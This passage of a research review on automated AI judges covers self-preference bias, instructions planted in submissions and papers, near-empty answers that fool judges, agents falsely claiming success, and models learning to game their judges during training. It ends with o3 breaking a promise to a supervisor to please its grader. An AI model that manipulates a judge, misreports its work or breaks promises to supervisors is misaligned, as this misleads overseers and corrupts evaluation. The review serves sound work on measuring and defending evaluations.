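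If judges prefer their own model's text because they recognise it, a contestant benefits only by using that same model, but if the cause is familiarity, a similar model should help too. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research in which judges favoured models that behave like themselves, which fits the familiarity explanation better.

### When a judge is right to prefer its own answer

A model that answers most questions better than its rivals ought to prefer its own answers. It is hard to tell this good judgement from bias when the task is a summary or a conversation, which has no correct answer. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) therefore used mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, whose answers a program can check. Eleven open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, each compared their own answers with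 those of seven rivals.

To separate justified from harmful self-preference, the researchers looked at questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct. On the mathematics problems, the largest judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was right 96.6% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

Both figures can be true because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. Suppose that out of 1,000 such questions, the judge's answer is correct on 960 and the rival's on 40. The judge picks its own answer on 950 of the 960 and on 34 of the 40. It is then right in 950 of the 984 cases where it picks its own answer, or 96.5%. But it also picks its own answer 85% of the time when that answer is wrong, and those 34 cases are the ones that matter to a contestant who wants a bad submission to win.

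Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, objected that even these cases may not be favouritism. A model that got a question wrong may be unable to tell which answer to that question is right, whoever wrote it. If it guessed, it would pick its own wrong answer half the time. So they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and had the judge compare that with the same correct answer. They count as self-preference only the difference

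P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

Researchers reran four earlier studies, including those by Chen and colleagues and by Panickssery and colleagues, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. For tasks without a checkable answer, they used other models to decide which answer was worse. On average, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained. About half of the results lost statistical significance, and 44% showed either no self-preference or a preference for other models' answers.

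Models varied widely around the average. On the mathematics problems, Llama 3.2 3B's self-preference fell from 30.6% to −5.1%, so it was more likely to pick another model's wrong answer than its own. Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 54.1% to 20.0%, but on only 20 questions. (These figures average the judge's probabilities, while Chen and colleagues counted its verdicts.) On multiple-choice questions, three of the larger models kept a surplus of 17 to 23 points. On the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used, GPT-4's self-preference fell to −18 points for one collection and −23 for the other. This considerably weakens the original evidence that GPT-4 favours its own summaries.

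The control may remove too much. If some of the replacement answers came from models related to the judge, the subtraction would partly cancel any preference for the whole model family, even though a contestant could still benefit from that preference. The two teams also disagree about whether it helps to have the judge reason step by step before its verdict. Chen and colleagues found that harmful self-preference fell when the judge did this. Roytburg and colleagues, who applied the control, found inconsistent effects, and self-preference seemed to increase for Qwen models.

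### Self-preference in newer judges

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, applied a similar control to open-ended tasks. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each model then judged its own answers against equal ones from other models. As a baseline, it also judged pairs of equal answers from other models, with one answer in each pair chosen in advance as the target.

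Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in both orders 74% of the time and the target answer in the baseline pairs 43% of the time, a bias of +0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer 19% of the time and the target 42%, a bias of −0.23. Overall, eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three were roughly neutral. The classification of answers as "equal" depends on two models' scores, though human experts agreed with it on about 80% of deliberately difficult pairs.

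More precise criteria do not necessarily remove self-preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested twelve judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on criteria that a program can check, such as whether an answer avoids commas or whether code passes a test. They divided each judge's false-positive rate on its own work by its rate on the work of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On code, GPT-5's ratio was 20, by far the highest, but 97% of its verdicts were correct, so the ratio compares small numbers of errors. GPT-5's own failures may also be harder to spot than those of weaker models, although Pombal and colleagues report that judges still favoured their own work after controls for difficulty. On simple writing instructions, only two of the twelve judges had a ratio significantly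 above 1.

In these tests, judges showed a similar preference for models from their own family. Self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers than when they marked each answer against a list of criteria. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, which could change the order of the leading models.

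### What a contestant needs to know about the judge

Formatting is the easiest of these biases to exploit without knowing which model is judging, since four of Soumik's five judges shared it and the fifth, GPT-4o, leaned slightly the same way. Padding is riskier because it helps with some judges and hurts with others. To exploit self-preference deliberately, a contestant has to know or guess the judge's model, or at least its family, and whether that model favours or disfavours its own text. Submitting text from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to a judge running the same model, for example, could hurt the contestant's chances. Other contestants will use the same model as the judge by accident, as some job applicants do.

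Soumik and Yang and colleagues compared answers of equal quality, so their figures show what can sway a judge when submissions are close in quality, but are little evidence of whether a poor submission could beat a good one.

All these tests were also static, so a low bias score doesn't show that a judge would resist a contestant that adapts to its verdicts. Such a contestant can combine length, formatting and tone, and may find preferences that no researcher has thought to test.

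The history of AlpacaEval suggests how contestants adapt. Its designers did not at first correct for length, because human raters had shown a similar preference for longer answers. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, according to Dubois and colleagues, AI systems could exploit the judge's preference in ways that would probably not have worked on people. When they introduced the correction, the biggest falls in rank were among open models trained with human feedback. That is consistent with developers having exploited the bias, but does not prove it. The correction also created a new weakness, because a developer could cut short its model's worst answers so that the formula would attribute their poor results to length. Dubois and colleagues had to adjust the formula to prevent this.

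## Controlled tests of judges with planted instructions and empty answers

Most tests of length and style compare answers of equal quality. Other tests start with a submission known to be bad, such as a poor translation or a rejected paper, and check whether adding something to it improves the verdict. Success rates in these tests range from zero to nearly 100%. Much of the variation comes from the judge's model and instructions and from how success is defined.

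### Why a judge can obey the text it is judging

Because the instructions and the submission reach the model as one sequence, anything in the submission can affect the verdict. Li and colleagues express the contestant's aim, in slightly simplified form, as choosing the submission r that maximises

P(top score | instructions, r)

An honest contestant raises this probability by doing better work, but other text can raise it too, such as a command to award full marks, a passage that imitates a finished assessment, or a phrase with no clear meaning. The contestant doesn't need to know why such text works.

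A human examiner who finds a request for full marks in an exam script knows that the candidate wrote it, but a model has to infer this. Markers showing where the submission begins and ends don't necessarily help. When Li and colleagues tried such markers on translations, manipulations succeeded 61% of the time, slightly more often than without them.

There is still little research on this problem. Al Masoud and colleagues screened 863 works for their 2026 survey of judge security and kept 45, some of which use judges as a defence rather than studying attacks on them. The survey admitted preprints only if at least one author had more than 5,000 citations, which probably excluded relevant work by newer researchers.

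### Commands planted in a submission

Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, drew on a Kaggle competition whose entrants wrote short essays meant to make several automated judges disagree. Nearly all the effective entries contained an explicit command to give a particular score. The researchers tested four attack methods on five judges, using 50 examples from each of four tasks. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the score by at least two points or reversed a choice between two answers.

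The four methods succeeded 35.7% to 53.2% of the time when the manipulation was in the submission, and 47.2% to 68.5% of the time when it was in the judge's own instructions, which a contestant normally can't change. A bare command planted in a submission worked in 42.3% of cases, more often than one of the elaborate methods.

The paper's highest figure is 73.8%, for an adaptive method against Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. That is probably too high for a contestant who controls only the submission. The paper's rates for each judge average 58.6% for this method, compared with 53.2% for manipulation through the submission, which suggests that they also include attacks made by other means. Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, repeats the 73.8% from the same experiments, so it isn't independent confirmation.

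Li and colleagues ran a broader comparison of 15 methods and 13 judge models in their August 2026 revision. An open model wrote deliberately poor answers to eight kinds of task, and people checked that each one was poor. On translation, the strongest method combined several kinds of planted text and succeeded in 94.6% of cases across four judges when they scored one answer at a time. When they had to choose between the poor answer and a good reference answer, they failed to pick the good one 51.1% of the time. In a small test with one judge, adding more rival answers reduced the success rate further, mostly when the number went from two to three.

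Failure rates also varied by task. Averaged over three methods and four judges, the judge failed to pick the good answer in 74.0% of comparisons of code summaries, but in about 30% of comparisons on logic, mathematics and factual recall. A mathematics problem has one right answer to check, unlike a summary, which can be good in several ways. Even on mathematics, two open models of similar size differed widely, with failure rates of 6.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 60.0% for Mistral 7B.

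### The effect of the judge's own instructions

An operator usually starts from a prompt template, a ready-made set of instructions with gaps for the question and the answers. Li and colleagues tested four small open judges on the same manipulated translations with three common templates. The figures are the share of comparisons in which the judge failed to pick the better translation, averaged over three methods.

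| Judge | Vanilla template | Arena-Hard template | Google Vertex template |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | 11.0% | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.0% | 15.4% | 9.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 40.3% | 61.7% | 44.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0% | 1.1% | 42.8% |

Changing only the template moved the rate for Llama by more than 40 points. The Arena-Hard template was the safest of the three for Llama and the worst for Mistral, so a template that is robust with one model may not protect another. The experiment covered only small models and one task, and larger models may be less sensitive to the wording.

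The same team's test of Alibaba Cloud's commercial judge is much weaker evidence, because it used only one flawed answer. The optimised manipulation succeeded there only when it combined a search that rewrote the answer in response to each score with a long stretch of irrelevant text. The basic version of the service then gave overall scores between about 4 and 8 out of 10, depending on the length of the added text, although the answer was just as flawed as before. The Plus version's score reached about 8 at one length and fell to about 1 at others. A contestant who couldn't see the scores might therefore have chosen a length that ruined its own submission.

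### Odd phrases, constant answers and near-empty answers

Some manipulations contain no command. In 2024, Raina and colleagues searched for short phrases that would raise a judge's score when added to almost any text. Maloyan and Namiot cite their finding that judges giving absolute marks were much more susceptible than judges comparing two texts. Li and colleagues later included the method among the fifteen they tested and found that techniques of this type transferred poorly between models. After correcting for changes in answer quality, they found that these techniques slightly lowered scores on average. However, every search had a fixed budget, and a contestant with a larger one might find better phrases.

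In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, also from 2024, Xiaosen Zheng, Tianyu Pang and colleagues topped chatbot leaderboards with a null model, a program that gives the same answer to every prompt. The answer had no useful content, but it took skill to produce because they optimised it to exploit the way a judge reads and compares two responses.

Fooling a judge with a near-empty answer takes almost no skill. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), by Zhao, Liu and colleagues, tested judges that are given a question, the correct answer and a contestant's response, and reply yes or no to whether the response is correct. Developers use such judges in training, where a yes earns the model a reward of 1 and a no earns 0. Many judges accepted a family of responses that contained nothing towards a solution. They included GPT-4o, Claude 4, Qwen2.5-72B and two models trained specifically to check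 answers against a reference. Tailoring the instructions to each judge did not remove the problem.

The judge was given the correct answer, so the difficulty of the questions can't explain these errors. The responses are also short enough for a model in training to produce by chance, and later experiments show that the reward then makes the model produce them more often.

### False accounts of an agent's own work

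An AI agent that books a hotel or fills in a form leaves a record of its actions, often with a running explanation of its reasons. Many judges read both. Because the agent writes the explanation, the explanation can be false even when the rest of the record is accurate.

*Gaming the Judge* (January 2026) isolated the effect of agents' explanations on judges' verdicts. The researchers collected 800 records of agents attempting tasks on websites and had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the explanations while leaving the actions and screenshots unchanged. Nine judges then decided whether each agent had succeeded. In one case, the task specified a check-in date of 30 March, but the agent chose 31 March. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its verdict from failure to success after the rewritten explanation claimed that the date was correct, even though the record of the agent's clicks contradicted the claim.

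False claims of progress had the largest effect, raising GPT-4o's false-positive rate by 27.3 percentage points, from about 29% to 56%. Making the explanation sound more confident typically added 5 to 10 points. The paper's summary gives the largest effect as a 90% increase, which is a relative figure. Relative figures can mislead here. The rate for o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, rose by 117%, but only from about 6% to 14%, so it still accepted far fewer failures than GPT-4o.

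When the researchers replaced the screenshots with written descriptions, the false claims still added 17.5 points to GPT-4o's false-positive rate. Misreading the screenshots may therefore explain part of the effect, but not most of it. Accuracy on the original records did not predict resistance either, since judges with similar accuracy differed widely in how much the rewriting affected them.

In a separate experiment in the same paper, two live agents built on GPT-5-mini attempted 50 tasks. One had instructions to report problems faithfully, and the other had instructions to play them down. They completed almost the same share of tasks, but GPT-4o overestimated the success rate of the agent that played problems down by 22.9 percentage points.

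Agents also give false accounts without being asked to. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that reported success after failing. It measured judges by AUROC, the chance that a judge correctly ranks a false success against a real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On customer-service tasks from the tau2-bench benchmark, none of the five judges scored above 0.65 with any of the instructions tested, even when given the full task specification.

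When the judges compared failures that the agent had reported honestly with failures it had presented as successes, they usually rated the honest ones as worse (AUROC between 0.18 and 0.30, below chance). The researchers attribute this to the judges treating a long, complex series of actions as evidence of completion, even if the agent had changed nothing. An agent would therefore score higher with such a judge by hiding a failure than by admitting it.

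### Whether newer and stronger judges are safer

Many of the highest rates come from models that are small, old or both. In 2025 tests, Maloyan and Namiot's most effective method succeeded 45.7% of the time against GPT-4 and 42.9% against Claude 3 Opus, compared with 58% to 74% against three open models. In *Gaming the Judge*, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini were among the more robust judges, apparently because they checked the explanation against the screenshots more carefully.

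But more capable judges aren't reliably more resistant. Li and colleagues found that attacks had an average success rate of 82.8% against GPT-5, higher than the 71.3% against the older GPT-4o, and 92.1% against gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. The lowest rate among the ten models they compared was 62.3%, against JudgeLM-13B, a much smaller model built for judging. The rate against its 7B version was 76.7%, which suggests that size may help within a family, though this is only one pair of models.

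*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (May 2026) tested more recent judges on peer review, comparing twelve models on papers from the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR. Instructions hidden from human readers lifted 65% to 76% of low-scoring papers above the acceptance threshold when the reviewer was a Gemini model or GPT-4o mini. The GPT-5 family, including GPT-5.4, was much more resistant. Some of this difference may come from leniency. Without manipulation, the Gemini models rated papers higher than human reviewers had and GPT-5.4 rated them lower, so the same rise in score could put more papers above the threshold with Gemini.

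*SafeReview* (April 2026) found that hidden instructions raised the average rating from 5.72 to 7.33 across several AI reviewers. The rise was 4.26 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking but only 0.31 for DeepReviewer-14B, an open model built for reviewing papers. Specialised training may therefore protect a judge better than general ability does, although the specialised checkers that accepted near-empty answers suggest that this protection is unreliable.

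How an operator combines models can also matter. In October 2026, *Beyond Imitation* planted text in 50 rejected papers and gave them to several review systems. One system, AI Reviewer, changed its scores only slightly by one of the two measures. The researchers suggest this was partly because its second-stage reviewer never receives the planted text. Their own system had the smallest average change, but the standard deviation of the changes was as high as 2.46, so the scores of some individual papers shifted a lot. This spread matters as much as the average because a contestant cares about its own paper.

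The newest judges named in these results are from the GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 generations, so the results do not show how later models would perform.

### Why success rates from different papers are hard to compare

GPT-5 looks highly vulnerable in one study and its model family looks resistant in another, but the results are compatible because the studies measure different things.

| Test | What counts as success | Judge | Success rate |
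|---|---|---|---|
| Maloyan and Namiot, 2025 | Score moves by 2 points or choice reverses | GPT-4 | 45.7% |
| *Gaming the Judge*, January 2026 | Judge reverses a correct verdict of failure | GPT-4o | 41.8% |
| *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, May 2026 | Low-scoring paper passes the threshold | Gemini models and GPT-4o mini | 65–76% |
| Li and colleagues, one answer, August 2026 | Score rises relative to measured quality | GPT-5 | 82.8% |
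| Li and colleagues, two answers, August 2026 | Judge fails to pick the good answer | Four judges | 51.1% |

For single answers, Li and colleagues correct the judge's score for changes in an independent measure of quality, then count any rise in the corrected score as a successful attack. An unchanged score therefore counts as a success if the added text made the answer measurably worse. The average corrected change for GPT-5 was equivalent to about 1.2 points out of 10. An attack that added one point to the score of every bad answer would have a 100% success rate by this definition, but might never get a bad answer past a threshold.

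Other manipulations had effects large enough to change almost any decision. Planted text telling gpt-oss-120B to disregard its instructions produced an average corrected change equivalent to 8.6 points on the same scale.

The definition can make as much difference as the choice of judge. Against Gemma 3 4B, the method with the 73.8% success rate had a verdict-change rate of only 35.6% in the same paper. Researchers also differ in whether they report the best method or an average. The GPT-4 figure in the table is for the most effective of four methods, while the GPT-5 figure averages seven. The rate for two answers includes mistakes the judge would have made without manipulation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the planted text.

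Some of the methods in these tests adapted to the judge's scores, but Li and colleagues did not test contestants who knew which defences were in place and designed their submissions to get around them, as a determined contestant might.

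## Experiments in which models learn to please a judge

In many of the tests described so far, researchers wrote the manipulations themselves, but a model can also find its own during training. When no program can check the work, developers often use an automated judge to supply the reward. The judge scores everything the model writes, and training adjusts the model slightly after each batch.

### How training can teach a model to exploit its judge

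Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward. Several of the experiments below use a form of it called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which one step works like this:

1. The model writes several answers, typically eight, to the same problem. It picks each word partly at random, so the answers differ.
2. The judge scores every answer, for example 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected.
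3. Software compares each score with the average for the group. The difference, adjusted for how widely the scores vary, is the answer's "advantage".
4. The software adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

If the judge accepts only one of the eight answers, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.5. If it accepts six, each gets about 0.5.

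The training software rewards any answer the judge accepts, whether or not it is right. When the judge accepts a wrong answer, the model becomes more likely to write similar ones. The judge then accepts more of them, and each further batch strengthens the tendency. The model can learn this without being told to cheat or understanding the judge's weakness, as long as it produces such answers by chance often enough for the rewards to add up.

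### Rising acceptance without rising accuracy

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The models first learned from 2,000 worked solutions, then had 150 to 250 steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO. In this second stage, a judge received the problem and the model's solution but not the correct answer, and the reward rose with the judge's confidence that the solution was right. To measure real progress, Wang tested the models on 200 problems outside the training set.

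The study paired the two models with eight judges in twelve combinations. None raised average accuracy by more than 4 percentage points at any stage. The table gives the results for the smaller model. A judge's AUC, measured before training, is the chance that it scores a correct answer above a wrong one.

| Judge | AUC | Answers accepted, start → step 150 | Answers correct, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
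| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |

By step 150, the OLMo-2 1B judge accepted nearly everything the model wrote, although only 2% of it was correct. With the larger Qwen2.5 3B as the judge, acceptance rose from 69% to 90% while accuracy fell only slightly, from 61% to 59%.

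A developer who watched only the training answers could have taken this for progress, because their accuracy rose at first in 11 of the 12 combinations. During training, the model samples its words partly at random, which often spoils a solution it could have got right. Training makes the sampling less random, so the sampled answers get closer to the model's single most likely answer. After 50 steps with the 3B judge, the larger model's sampled answers had gained 23 points in accuracy, but its most likely answers had gained only 3.5, which could be chance.

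The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly ordinary, confident solutions. In one, three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the model gave the total as 31 instead of 41, yet even the 7B judge accepted it. In a sample of 220 accepted answers that the marking software had counted as wrong, the most common first error was a wrong plan (127 cases), followed by a slip in arithmetic (54) and a misread quantity (28). The accepted wrong answers were shorter than the rejected ones in nearly every combination, so padding does not explain why they were accepted.

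To test whether the judges caused these results, Wang repeated the training with correctness as the reward. The larger model's accuracy then rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges had caused its earlier failure to improve. The smaller model gained 2.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance, and it may have been unable to learn much in 150 steps. But it ended at about 32%, so the judges seem to have caused the earlier falls to 9% and 2%. The control had only two runs per model.

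### Judge quality and the gap in capability

A judge may fail because it is poor at judging or because the model it assesses is too capable for it. The difference matters to AI developers who plan to use an older model to supervise the training of a newer, stronger one.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as its judge. The trainee started slightly below the judge's accuracy of about 66% and soon overtook it. Its accuracy peaked at about 73%, compared with 77% when a program checked the answers, and then declined while the reward kept rising. With a still weaker judge, the decline began sooner. This could be due to the judge's lower quality or to the wider gap in ability between the judge and the trainee.

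Wang tried to separate the two by comparing the 0.5B model under the 3B judge with the 1.5B model under the 7B judge. The 3B judge was 6.3 times the size of its trainee, and the 7B judge 4.9 times. If the gap decided the outcome, the 3B judge should have held out at least as long. The study tracked this with a "fooled fraction",

h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

where F is the judge's current false-positive rate and F₀ the rate before training. Under the 3B judge, the smaller model raised the false-positive rate from about 27% to 86%, which gives h = 0.81. That judge reached h = 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner than the 7B judge did with the larger model. Another pair, also chosen before the comparison, pointed the same way.

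These pairs are evidence against the gap being the main cause, but they don't settle the question. Across all twelve combinations, the final fooled fraction correlated at −0.69 with the judge's AUC and −0.30 with the gap, but with so few data points the difference could be chance. Only one judge was smaller than its trainee, and it solved about as many problems as the trainee (58.5% versus 61%), so the experiment barely tested the case that Kenton and colleagues studied.

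Across model families, a judge's size was a poor predictor of its quality. With the 0.5B model, the final fooled fraction was 0.37 for the 7B Qwen judge, 0.67 for the 8B Llama judge and 0.85 for the 7B OLMo-2 judge. Within each family, the larger judge did better.

### Predicting which weakness a model exploits first

A judge that is more accurate overall can still be easier to exploit. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) compared a judge trained specifically to check answers with the general model it was based on. The specialised judge was more accurate (97.9% against 93.3%), but on hard problems, models in training exploited it in all three runs and exploited the general model in only one of three.

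Their explanation starts from the training steps above. A pattern of answer can spread only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it. They call the expected number of rewarded answers per step the pattern's exposure:

exposure = answers per step × rate of production × false-positive rate

Suppose a model writes 256 answers per step. Pattern A makes up 2% of them and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, which gives about 3.1 rewarded answers per step. Pattern B makes up 1% and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, which gives about 2.3. Someone who tested only the judge would worry more about B, but A's higher exposure predicts that it will take over first.

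The 14 patterns in the experiment were known kinds of answer that contain no solution, similar to the near-empty answers that misled many fixed judges. The judges had the correct answer for comparison. Lyu and colleagues measured how often each judge accepted each pattern on 471 problems and how often the model produced it. They recorded the exposure scores before training began.

The original model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, almost never produced the patterns by itself. Only 19 of its 174,760 answers contained any of the 14 patterns, so the exposure would have been below 0.03 even if a judge had accepted all of them. The researchers therefore trained the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with examples of the patterns. They assigned each pattern a share of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the set in rotation, regardless of how often the judges accepted it.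 Together, the examples made up about a quarter of the set.

The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each. Twenty-four covered every combination of four judges, hard or easy problems, and three starting versions of the model. Nine tested the predictions on three further judges, and three used a model without planted patterns. A pattern counted as exploited once the rate of wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two checks in a row.

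Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take over was the one with the highest exposure, which is the product of a pattern's false-positive rate and how often the model produced it. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 runs and was the one produced most often in only 2. In 5 runs it led on neither measure. Exposure also predicted whether a model would exploit a pattern at all better than the false-positive rate alone did, but by a smaller margin (an AUC of 0.974 against 0.937).

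Exposure also predicted how quickly a pattern took over. A pattern with twice the exposure took about half as many steps, as expected if a takeover requires a roughly fixed number of rewards. In the main runs, patterns had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded answers by the time they took over, and none with an exposure below 1.92 did so.

Because the patterns were planted artificially, the runs give little evidence about how often such patterns arise naturally. They show which weakness a model exploits first once it already produces several of the patterns. None of the three runs without planted patterns led to exploitation. Six further runs came closer to ordinary conditions, with only two patterns planted in 3% to 3.8% of the examples. Exposure correctly predicted which weakness the model would exploit first in all six.

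Closing one weakness did not protect the judge for long. In four repeat runs, the researchers blocked a single pattern by rule. In two of them, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, but a different pattern had been winning before the block and won again. In the other two, they blocked the winning pattern, which delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps before another pattern took over. Exposure had predicted three of the four winners, but it does not predict what happens after the first takeover. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often than the original winner later gained ground on it or replaced it.

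### Why hard problems are riskier

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the untrained model solved once or twice in eight tries, and none on easy problems, which it solved five to seven times. This may be because the formula for the advantage gives an accepted answer more weight when fewer others in its group are accepted. The vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of early answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of those to easy ones. Lyu and colleagues calculate that an accepted exploit therefore had about 2.6 times the advantage on a hard problem that it would have had on an easy one. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, which may explain part of the difference.

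Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, reaches a similar conclusion by simple accounting. If a is the share of correct answers, the amount by which a judge overrates a model is

acceptance − a = (1 − a) × false-positive rate − a × share of correct answers rejected

The judge's overestimate can never exceed 1 − a, the share of wrong answers. When Zhou kept a model from reasoning step by step, it got 21% of problems right, and after training the judge overrated it by 73.5 points out of a possible 79. When the model could reason, it began at 84%, and the overestimate reached only 8.6 points. A judge is therefore most at risk of overrating contestants when they get most answers wrong.

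### Small models and frozen judges

The models that Wang and Lyu and colleagues trained are tiny by current standards. A larger model might find subtler weaknesses in the judge, or it might improve enough at the task to rely on them less. The DeepMind experiment suggests that both happen to some extent, since the Gemini model made real progress before its accuracy fell. But that experiment covered only one task and used only Gemini 2.5 models.

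One of the two small-model studies also produced fluent wrong solutions, while the other produced answers with no solution in them, so it is risky to generalise from either. The planting explains much of the difference. Another likely reason is that a judge given the correct answer can reject a fluent mistake, so it accepts only stranger answers. Calculating exposure requires a list of patterns to test for, and a plausible solution with one wrong sum would be hard to include.

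In both studies the judge did not change during training, which makes the results easier to interpret but gives the model a fixed target. An organisation that leaves the same judge in place for months also gives contestants a fixed target. A developer could retrain the judge to resist what the model has learned, a defence discussed later.

The models in these experiments also get an unusually large amount of feedback. A run in Wang's study involved at least 9,600 verdicts, and a run in the exposure study involved 76,800. Outside training, few contestants could get that many verdicts without a copy of the judge.

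### Whether answers trained for one judge mislead others

If judges had different weaknesses, an operator could catch a model trained to please one judge by asking another. Zhou tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that judged its own answers to GSM8K problems and was then trained to prefer those it had accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Other models that had not been through this training then judged the answers.

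| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

So even when three judges from different families all had to agree, they accepted more than half of the wrong answers. But when Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B as both writer and judge, acceptance rose in only three of five runs.

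Wang found weaker transfer. Wrong answers that fooled the smallest Qwen judge rarely fooled a Llama model. Answers trained against the 3B and 7B Qwen judges fooled it some of the time, at rates between 0.07 and 0.36.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied open-ended writing, which has no answer key. They used the large open model gpt-oss-120b as a stand-in for ground truth and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores. They then used these smaller models as judges to train other models. Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first.

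With judges that scored without reasoning first, the trained models eventually earned nearly the maximum score from their own judge while gpt-oss-120b rated them lower and lower. Using a larger judge only delayed this. With judges that reasoned first, the ratings from gpt-oss-120b rose as well, slowly at first and then sharply after about 700 to 1,000 steps. However, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had learned to earn high ratings by combining needless refusals with text aimed at the judge, including praise of its own answer. The researchers found this in all 100 examples they inspected. Adding rules against this behaviour to gpt-oss-120b's instructions did not stop it.

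The small judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, so it is not very surprising that they shared its weaknesses. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without that material, the models fooled only their own judge. But the Llama model also did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with different questions, where GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers. In creative writing it beat the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time, which put it above Gemini 2.5. On the benchmark's harder general questions it scored only 39%, although a version trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers reached 86%. Models trained from two Qwen starting points did worse on the benchmark, so the result depends partly on the model.

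A 14B judge without reasoning scored 0.88 for agreement with gpt-oss-120b, where 1 is perfect, and a 4B judge with reasoning scored 0.86. The models trained against them behaved very differently, which ordinary validation of the judges would not have revealed.

### Reward-seeking in versions of o3

A model that has learned to work out what any grader rewards could keep its advantage when the judge changes, unlike one that has learned a single trick. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for that broader habit in o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

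A model that wants to please its grader is hard to distinguish from one that wants to help its user, because both act alike whenever the grader rewards helpful work. Researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research therefore trained two copies of the same model to hold opposite beliefs. One copy was trained on thousands of invented documents in which OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership demands finishing the task at any cost. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

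A version of o3 from late in its reinforcement learning broke the promise 87% of the time when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it supposedly rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The documents about a grader that rewards finished tasks did not make the late version worse, since it had broken the promise about as often before. The gap came from the sharp drop when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty, even though the company's leadership supposedly did not value it.

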